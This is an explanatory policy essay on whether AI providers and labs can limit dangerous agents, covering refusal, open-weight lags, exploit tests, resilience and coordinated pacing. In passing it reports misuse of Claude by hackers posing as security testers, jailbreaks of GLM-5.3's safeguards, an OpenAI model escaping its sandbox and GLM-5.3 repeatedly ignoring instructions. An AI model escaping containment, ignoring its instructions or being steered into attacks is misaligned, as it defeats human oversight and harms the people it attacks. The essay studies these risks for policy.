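- **OpenAI.** In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that its staff had broken terms against using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI had its own models to work with, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.
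- **Chinese-owned companies.** In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority owners in China, citing legal and security risks. Z.ai promptly offered to help Claude customers move to its own models.
- **An Israeli military unit.** Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services in September 2025 after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. According to the newspaper, the unit planned to move its data to Amazon.

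Only the Microsoft case was a provider's response to alleged harm by a particular customer. In nearly all the cases, the customer had a substitute, or a competitor quickly offered one.

### The condition for control

Providers can keep dangerous agents out of operators' hands only while operators can't build them from models available elsewhere, including open-weight models, stolen weights and models from providers with looser rules. A model that isn't capable enough as released could become so through further training or a better scaffold.

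Suppose the danger threshold is 100 on a capability scale. Two careful providers sell access to models that score 105 and 110, and the best open-weight model reaches 90 with every improvement an operator could make. The two providers can prevent all dangerous customers from running a dangerous agent by refusing to serve them. If another lab then releases an open-weight model that reaches 101, the same customers can download it. Refusing them still has some value if a model at 110 would let them do more harm than one at 101, but it no longer prevents them from running a dangerous agent.

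The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about this condition. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, but Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a model with the same level of ability. If that was the only ability at stake, suspending Fable 5 barely reduced the risk. But the demonstration doesn't establish the most an attacker could do with a jailbreak, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in restoring its product.

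### How long provider control has lasted

Providers controlled access to GPT-5.2's level of ability for about six months, from the model's release in December 2025 until Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The two models performed equally well in CAISI's tests, and Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports roughly equal scores on a general index of ability.

Operators adopted GLM-5.2 quickly. Its daily volume on Vercel's gateway grew about 50-fold in its first two weeks, though from a very low base. The model cost about a fifth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

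Control over Fable 5's general level of ability lasted for less time. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Less than five months later, in early November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched or slightly beat Fable 5's successor on two general indexes. However, Mozilla notes that one of these indexes scores Fable 5 as customers receive it, with a fallback for requests it doesn't answer itself. The underlying model may be stronger than its score.

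Providers have kept control of hacking ability for longer, since about six months after the April 2026 jump by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, open-weight models still hadn't matched it. General indexes may therefore understate how long providers control dangerous abilities. Even so, a provider that refuses dangerous customers should expect to gain months rather than years, unless other labs stop publishing weights.

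### Switching and false identities

Refusal also fails if another provider accepts the customer. Lambert counted four substantial providers of closed models in February 2026. Suppose all four sell access to a model above the danger threshold, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing a given dangerous customer. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. If one provider relaxes its rules and refuses only half the time, the chance rises to 64%. If anyone can download a model above the threshold, the customer's chance of getting access to one is 100%.

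A scaffold can split a job among different companies' models so that no company sees the full plan. The customer then doesn't need to find one provider willing to do the whole job. Ordinary customers already spread their work across many models. Vercel found that its high-volume workloads used more than 30 on average.

Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code. Three in four teams that used the gateway heavily in both June and July 2026 changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. Customers on OpenRouter shifted their spending even faster after Google launched a new Gemini model. Google's share of spending on Google and Anthropic models rose by over ten percentage points in a week, to 51.5%, according to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026).

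Large companies may find it much harder to switch model providers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (2026), a Chinese business article, argues that Anthropic's customers build its models into their core work and would face very high costs if they moved. This is compatible with Vercel's data, because a company can easily change one line of code and still need months to retest everything that depends on it. An attacker who needs one agent for one attack has little to retest, so the work of switching holds back legitimate businesses more than attackers.

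A banned customer can also return under another name. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and copy its abilities, even though Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

Attackers can lie to the model as well as to the company. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. They told Claude that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that seemed harmless. Anthropic closed the accounts as it found them, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded. It eventually stopped the campaign through monitoring, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the model on their own chips.

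Providers know even less about people who use an agent through another company's product. Staufer and colleagues describe how this arrangement divides responsibility between the company offering the agent-building platform, which can't foresee every use, and the business deploying the agent, which can't inspect the model. They found no documented safeguards against harmful actions for nine of the 30 products, so the model provider's controls may be the main protection in those cases.

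### The commercial pressure to be lenient

Providers earn money by selling the access they would have to refuse. About 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and developers who use its models through its API, according to 凤凰网. The top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, according to figures from the payments company Ramp reported by Fortune (2026), so losing a few of these customers would be expensive.

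But the same concentration means that a provider loses little revenue by closing a small customer's account, such as that of an unknown group spending $10,000 a month. Commercial pressure is therefore most likely to distort decisions about large customers, or about rules that inconvenience everyone. Anthropic says that many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, and that keeping customers' data for 30 days carried "real costs" in its dealings with them.

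If customers leave over such rules, providers may compete to be the least strict. Anthropic's argument that GPT-5.5 could already do what the government objected to suggests how this might happen. Each provider can reasonably say that refusing a task achieves nothing while a rival allows it, so the most lenient provider sets the standard for all of them. Open-weight models lower that standard further, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks in SaferAI's test.

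The spending figures are some evidence that this pressure is weak so far. Anthropic kept 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway in July 2026 while charging 4.4 times as much per token as the other labs on average, and Fable 5 quickly grew to 13% of all spending despite the complaints. Customers seem willing to accept strict rules and high prices for a better model. That could change as alternatives improve. In Ramp's data, frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Meta and Microsoft also want their employees to stop using Claude, and *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) attributes this to a wish to rely less on outside suppliers.

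### When every operator has the same model

Dependence on a few providers is also risky. Staufer and colleagues warn that a price change, an outage or a decline in safety at one provider could affect every product built on its models. If an update makes a model more willing to deceive its users, thousands of agents may start deceiving people in the same week, even though their operators changed nothing. This would be a common-cause failure. Similarly, an attacker could use one jailbreak against many products.

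Spreading operators across more models would limit the damage from any single flaw. But evaluators would have more models to test, so they could examine each one less thoroughly than they can with three dominant families. More providers would also have to refuse a dangerous customer.

Agents built on open-weight models can also share faults, because thousands of operators may download the same model. Open weights also make a fault harder to repair, because the developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that operators replace their copies. Lambert observes that many users set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough.

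## Whether builders behind the frontier are dangerous

An operator who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and still uses it falls further behind the best closed models every month. Whether that makes the operator less dangerous depends on the kind of harm.

Some harms depend on an agent's absolute capability. An agent that can guide somebody through making a lethal virus can still do so after other people have built better agents, so every builder who can make such an agent adds to the danger, however far behind the frontier they are. Other harms depend on how capable the agent is relative to the defenders. An agent that can break into most banks today may be useless against them in two years, once the banks have used stronger models to find and fix their flaws. For these harms, the conduct of the leading developers matters most, because nobody has a stronger model to use against their agents.

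Suppose an agent becomes dangerous at a score of 100, one lab reaches 100 today, and 50 followers reach it next year. On the absolute view, there will be 51 dangerous builders next year. But if defenders use the year to raise the score at which an agent becomes dangerous to 120, and the lab reaches 130, only the lab will be dangerous.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes a similar distinction between policies that target the frontier and policies that target a fixed capability. She puts biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in the second group. She compares restricting them to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil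 contains traces of uranium. Some people reply that the newest model can always defend against older ones, which Toner thinks is true to some extent in some cases.

### Which harms fit which view

Biological weapons fit the absolute view best. A defender with a better model can't recall a released virus. Defenders have to develop a vaccine, test it and get it to billions of people, whereas the attacker only has to succeed once. If the attacker runs an open-weight model privately, no provider can watch for the preparations. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that this makes an approach based on nuclear safeguards insufficient.

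However, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that a biological attack takes materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how as well as a model. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials without having a better model than the attacker. As long as those checks work, many people with a capable enough model still can't carry out an attack.

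Cyberattacks fit both views, depending on the victim. A software flaw stops being useful to an attacker once the victim has fixed it, and defenders with stronger models can find flaws first. But most attacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Security teams often have to test a fix before installing it, and many fixes require shutting systems down for a while. A hospital that runs three-year-old software gains nothing from the newest model's discoveries, so an attacker with an old model is still a danger to it.

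The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that people should worry more about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model behind the frontier, than about Mythos, the closed leader. Criminals can run GLM-5.2 privately and have it manage teams of hacking agents. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved every time, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6, so an attacker with a fixed budget gets about two and a half times as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

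An agent acting outside human control fits the relative view better, at least if the fear is that it takes over. Such an agent would have to overcome governments, companies and whatever AI systems they use to stop it. The leader's agent is the hardest to contain because no stronger system exists. An agent built behind the frontier would face stronger systems, but this makes it easier to contain only if those systems are under human control. If they share a flaw with the escaped agent, they add to the danger.

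An agent built behind the frontier could also catch up if it escaped. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe agents that copy themselves onto the internet, acquire resources and become extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving themselves. They call this speculative and are highly uncertain whether rapid self-improvement will happen. An agent that could make a biological weapon would be dangerous in the absolute sense, whether or not it acted on a person's instructions. GLM-5.3 already gives some reason to worry about control. The security firm Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

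### The lag as preparation time

When a leading lab develops a dangerous capability and keeps the model private, everyone else gets a warning of what followers will soon be able to do. Toner calls the time until the capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can use this time to train the operators of power grids and water systems, put the best models into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to recover from attacks. Many of these measures don't involve AI.

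*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes controls on AI, which change what capabilities exist and who has them, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from capabilities that have already spread. Society can adapt by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, or repairing the damage afterwards. For example, laws might deter a cyberattack on a power grid, better security might block it, and backup generators might limit the harm if the grid fails. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls that becomes more necessary as the number of developers grows.

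If followers lag by L months, forecasters see the capability coming W months before it appears, and a defence takes D months to put in place, society is exposed for

D − (L + W)

months, or not at all if the result is negative. With a lag of six months, no forecast and a defence that takes two years, the exposure lasts 18 months. A forecast one year ahead cuts it to six. Toner favours lengthening the buffer from both ends, with better forecasts of dangerous capabilities and with limited efforts to delay their spread.

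The lag in hacking ability was about six to seven months in October 2026. Some defences can be put in place well within that time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Other defences take much longer. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices for AI developers take over two years to prepare, and they expect securing models against the most capable attackers to take years of concerted effort. Developing a broad vaccine or rebuilding a hospital network would probably also take years.

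Anthropic tried to use the buffer deliberately by giving Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. These defenders found over 10,000 flaws in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) announced that similar capabilities had reached the public in GLM-5.3. Z.ai had added a short buffer of its own by delaying the weights for two weeks and giving selected security partners early access (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

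A developer that builds a model and restricts access to it can therefore let defenders use it before attackers do, which wouldn't be possible if the model were never built. The model could still escape or be stolen, and the developer's success may encourage followers. Early access seems to have helped defenders a lot against hacking, but this argument for building a model is much weaker when the main danger is that nobody can control it.

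The buffer can also end without a new release. Toner worries that somebody will find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. This worry is realistic, because GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 with the same base model.

### Epoch AI's exploit test

Mozilla publishes its source code, including security fixes, before it ships the next version of Firefox. The time between publishing a fix and getting it to users is called the patch gap. An attacker who recognises a fix during that time can work out what it repairs and attack people who don't have it yet. Few attackers used to have the expertise to do this.

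GLM-5.3 built the Firefox exploits, for about $1,000 each, in a test meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model got the browser, some simple tools and only the information that was public on the release day. Its first instruction was to look for fixes that hadn't shipped yet. After that, it worked without help and chose which flaws to use, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026).

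The model had to build a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions. It had up to 48 hours for each, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work, and the model never refused, though the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

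The $1,000 excludes preparation costs. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, or about $17,000 per version, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A real attacker might not need all of that. Ament and colleagues spent about as much again on Google's Chrome browser without breaking it, but they think better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

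The six successes are also less independent than they look. Attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw as well as the one the fix revealed. An attacker would presumably have kept the second flaw secret, but the researchers reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the next attack should be harder.

Even so, the test is bad news for the idea that defenders are safe as long as they have the stronger model. Working backwards from a fix is easier than finding the flaw from nothing. When a leading model finds a flaw and the defender publishes the repair, a follower months behind can learn from it, so a large effort to fix software also gives attackers many more clues. Closed models had shown the same ability earlier in the year, when Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. (Epoch AI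 counted browser versions and let the model pick among the fixes, so the two success rates aren't comparable.)

A buffer of several months doesn't help much if users are still exposed for a week while they wait for a fix. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit and the fix arrives in the next update, the exploit works for about five days, and for longer on computers that update late. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. That would be much easier than keeping open-weight models away from every possible attacker.

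Real attackers already exploit new flaws quickly. Digital Today reports that they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, in under ten hours. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think that defenders will usually benefit more. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should stop trying to limit who has powerful AI and build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They give several reasons:

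- **Models often can't tell what their work is for.** A persuasive email might be part of a fraud or of a marketing campaign. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff are therefore better protection than a model that refuses to write emails.
- **Defenders can inspect their own systems.** They can run the same tools as attackers, with better access, and fix what they find. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and free access to them ended up strengthening security.
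- **Restrictions wear out.** As training gets cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive controls to keep the same capability scarce.
- **Concentration is fragile.** Besides the danger of shared flaws, a society that relies on secrecy has no other defence ready if a model leaks.

The record in cybersecurity supports much of this. Mozilla did over a year's worth of repairs in a month, and Chrome withstood $100,000 of attacks. Restriction also gained only a few months before GLM-5.3 appeared. But Mozilla's and Chrome's defenders are among the best in the world. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in the later essay that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and that attackers can adopt new technology without the delays that organisations face.

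The evidence is more mixed for the claim that safeguards inside models are inherently brittle. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, but the difference is plausible because a provider has extra controls.

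Building resilience also takes many people. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that a government can restrict a few AI companies by executive order, whereas improving the security of thousands of hospitals takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. They suspect this is why the US government has done so little. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, a 2025 essay on Bruce Schneier's site, suggests that networks could eventually find and repair their own flaws without waiting for the software's maker. That would shrink the patch gap, but only for organisations that have such a network.

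The two authors accept some delays. They think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. This is close to Toner's position. On this view, a lab's restraint lengthens the buffer but achieves little if nobody uses the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest on loss of control. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk and expect people to trust a system with important tasks only after it has proved reliable in minor ones. Yet an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox in the summer of 2026, and an agent that breaks out gains access that nobody chose to give it. They also concede that some policies they favour for resilience, such as encouraging open model releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Toner explicitly leaves takeover out of her argument, because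 people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none adapting to machines smarter than themselves.

### When no defence is good enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the opposite extreme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Scientists couldn't have kept the secret for long, and governments couldn't have confiscated all the glass and metal. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to destroy a city, but that would be enough for cities to be destroyed, because anyone could make a bomb.

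Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. The present order is vulnerable because states can't reliably stop small groups from acting, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

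Attacks that are hard to carry out could still destroy civilisation if each one does enough damage. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive, but Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions. He notes that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

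The number of groups able to attack matters enormously in such a world. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of attempting an attack, and one success is enough. The median time until the first success is then:

| Groups able to attack | Defences stop 90% of attempts | Defences stop 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 years | 690 years |
| 10,000 | 7 years | 69 years |
| 100,000 | 8 months | 7 years |

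If the number of groups grows tenfold while the share of attacks that get through falls tenfold, the same number of attacks succeed. Stopping 99% of ordinary cyberattacks would be very good, because victims can recover from the rest, but the same success rate against a pathogen that could end civilisation might only delay that outcome by a few years.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The evidence so far doesn't settle it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have them. The Firefox test falls far short of his threshold, since the harm was stolen files and passwords, and Mozilla could repair the flaws. Biology is more worrying, and much there depends on whether AI agents can make up for the lack of practical skill and specialised equipment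 that still holds attackers back.

A vulnerable world stops being vulnerable if somebody invents an affordable protection, and an adaptation buffer is then worth having because it gives people time to invent it. If no protection is possible, a buffer only delays the disaster. Bostrom thinks the general solution would be extremely effective policing, including worldwide surveillance, together with strong global governance. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA for all laboratories instead of letting laboratories buy their own machines.

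Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to control the materials for biological weapons, so the two sides agree about the most urgent case. They disagree about what to do if such controls fail. Bostrom's answer would require watching everyone who could attack. Toner considers that kind of regime oppressive, and increasingly ineffective as a capability gets cheaper. The surveillance would be easier to set up while only a few labs have the capability, but those labs may not yet have shown anyone that it is needed.

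## Whether a few leading labs can hold a joint limit

As long as only a few labs can build a dangerous agent, they could agree to slow down together. A common rule would relieve each lab of the fear that its rivals will overtake it while it holds back. But each lab could still gain by secretly breaking the rule, and labs outside the agreement could carry on as before. Whether the limit holds therefore depends on how many labs have to keep to it and how far behind the most capable outside lab is.

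### Why more parties make agreement harder

Economists study a similar problem in price-fixing. Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and customers always buy from the cheapest. If all the firms charge a high price, they share a profit of 1 in each period, so each gets 1/n. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole profit of 1, but only once, because the others then cut their prices to cost and nobody makes a profit again. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

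(1/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three firms can cooperate if the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, is at least 0.67. Ten firms need 0.9, and fifty need 0.98. The threshold rises because, as the number of firms grows, each has a smaller share to lose and its gain from cheating approaches the whole market's profit.

A "period" in this game is the time the other firms take to notice the cheating and respond. The same condition therefore sets a limit on how long detection can take:

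| Firms | Discount factor needed | Longest detection time if next year's profit is worth 91% of this year's | Longest detection time if it is worth 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 4 years 3 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2 years 4 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 13 months | 8 weeks |
| 50 | 0.98 | 2.5 months | 11 days |

The 91% corresponds to an ordinary interest rate of 10%. A lab that sees an even chance each year that someone will permanently win the AI race might use a figure closer to 50% instead of 91%. To hold a joint limit, five such labs would have to detect cheating within about four months, but a lab can easily keep a new model private for that long.

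The comparison with AI is loose. A firm that cuts its price gains one period's profit, whereas a lab that breaks a limit might gain a lead that no later punishment can take away. However, the lab also risks a catastrophe that would harm it too, a risk the firm doesn't face.

Experiments with people suggest that cooperation fails even in quite small groups. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler had people play firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce. Pairs sometimes managed to hold production down and keep prices high. Groups of three produced roughly what theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, and groups of four or five never cooperated. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined earlier experiments with two of their own and found that cooperation declined from two firms to three and again from three to four.

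These results are about tacit cooperation, in which firms don't communicate. AI labs can talk to each other, and that helps. Fonseca and Normann (2012) found in price-setting experiments that communication raised profits for every group size, with the largest gain in medium-sized groups. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products resembles what competition law forbids. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

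### When two firms can pace themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race) at every moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits.

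A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises. The firms can both race, or they can "pace" the frontier by keeping it level with the safety threshold. What they do depends on the effective hazard, a single figure for how dangerous racing is:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.** This quantity is the extra profit growth they get if both race instead of both pacing. The danger is too small to outweigh it.
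- **Between that level and (1 − g)α, they may do either.** Both would be better off pacing, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races.
- **Above (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing, and constant racing is no longer stable.** The danger is so great that a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, each is worth about 16% more when both pace than when both race. But if one firm has a small lead and slows down until a rival determined to race catches up, it is worth about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. A very small expected loss can therefore keep both firms racing, even though both would be better off pacing together.

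Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm does better by racing only if its rival races too. If the labs are in that range, convincing each of them that the others will slow down may be enough to hold a joint limit.

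Pacing requires the leader to give up its advantage and let its rival catch up. The leader also has to start early enough. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, it prefers to keep racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and would itself be dangerous. Faster progress on safety and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and they would slow down more readily if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

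Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's models only when they are deployed, some time after development. A firm can use that time to race unnoticed and build a lead. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing at any delay, and if it is above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at every delay. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain pacing only up to some maximum delay, which is longer the more dangerous they think racing is. With the example's other values and a constant hazard, the maximum is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

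Outside evaluators working inside a lab could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. Amodei proposed such evaluators in September 2026, and he says Anthropic has since begun working with them. They also need a clear rule to check, because labs can't detect a breach of a limit that nobody has defined. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) supports developing ways to pace AI but says "no one knows what that means" in practice.

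Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it can't show how much harder a joint limit would be to hold with three firms or ten. They think the model might also apply to the United States and China. That case is more hopeful than one with many companies, provided that each government can control its own labs.

### How long a limit lasts when outsiders keep going

Suppose the leading labs keep to a joint limit, while followers L months behind carry on at the usual pace. If the leaders stop completely, the followers draw level after L months. If the leaders slow to a fraction s of the usual pace, the gap closes more slowly and lasts

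L / (1 − s)

months. AISI's estimates for hacking in mid-2026 put the best open models four to seven months behind. With those two lags, the limit lasts:

| Leaders' speed | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 4 months | 7 months |
| A quarter of the usual pace | 5.3 months | 9.3 months |
| Half | 8 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters | 16 months | 28 months |

Leaders can slow down for longer than they can stop before the followers catch up, but either way they delay the frontier by at most L months. For example, leaders that spend eight months at half speed make four months of progress, so they end up four months behind where they would have been, just as if they had stopped for four months.

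Amodei's November plan would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next one, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). If each wait delays the next model by the full 60 to 90 days, a lab with a four-month lead could wait once or twice before its followers catch up, and a lab with a seven-month lead could wait two or three times. The actual delay would be shorter, because the lab could keep doing research with its older models.

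How much a wait slows a lab also depends on how fast the lab usually works. If a new generation normally takes six months, a 90-day wait cuts the lab's speed to two-thirds of normal. If AI has sped up research so much that a generation takes three months, the same wait cuts it to half. A fixed wait therefore slows labs most when progress is fastest, which is presumably when they most need the wait.

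But Amodei hopes for much more time than these lags provide. In his September essay, he suggests that labs could greatly reduce the risk if they had "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment. Labs that are seven months ahead can't delay for a year without losing their lead, unless the followers slow down too.

Bringing more labs into the agreement would leave the nearest outsider further behind, but it would also make the agreement harder to keep. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed, SpaceXAI and Meta would still be free to catch up. Including those two would raise the discount factor needed in the price-setting game from 0.67 to 0.8. Adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as well would raise it to 0.89, but the remaining outsiders would probably be much further behind and take longer to catch up.

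### Whether followers would slow down too

Followers get much of their speed from copying the leaders, but the calculation assumes they don't need them. If the followers' speed falls to a fraction f of the usual pace when the leaders slow down, the limit lasts L / (f − s) months. If followers fell to half speed, a complete halt by the leaders would last eight months with a four-month lag and 14 months with a seven-month lag.

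That is probably too optimistic for the first few months of a halt. The leaders have already shown what works up to their own level, so followers can keep copying until they reach it. After that, followers would have to find new methods themselves, which may slow them greatly. Other labs copied OpenAI's o1 quickly, but we can't infer from that how long they would have taken without the example.

The leaders can also make copying harder by releasing fewer details and blocking attempts to train on their models' answers. Governments can restrict chips. Moonshot reportedly forecast that losing all its overseas computing power would roughly halve its pace. These measures would help a limit last longer, but each makes China less likely to see it as a joint project.

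### What the labs promised in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it requires for its models, and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause training if its safeguards weren't good enough. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. In June, according to Axios, it became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

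The *Pacing the Frontier* letter followed in July. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing down later, but did not ask any company to slow down at that time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Competitors could easily sign because none of them had to give anything up.

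By early September, Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown. He proposed evaluators inside each lab, common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, though two days earlier Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued against slowing down.

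On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee at each company to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. He told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

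The Accord has no speed limit, even though the leaders of four signatory companies had backed a slowdown 17 days earlier. Gan's model suggests that audits without such a limit do not remove the incentive to race. But auditors and board committees could become part of a system for checking one, and the Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law.

Amodei set out his plan for such a law on 30 November. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic also acted alone, delaying the main training of its next models until January, at least six weeks later than planned. It promised that if a model advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capability research during the first 14 days after training. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model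 slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart".

If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half of Anthropic's lead. The 14-day wait uses up much less of it, but Olle Häggström, a critic of the AI race, considers that wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down slightly.

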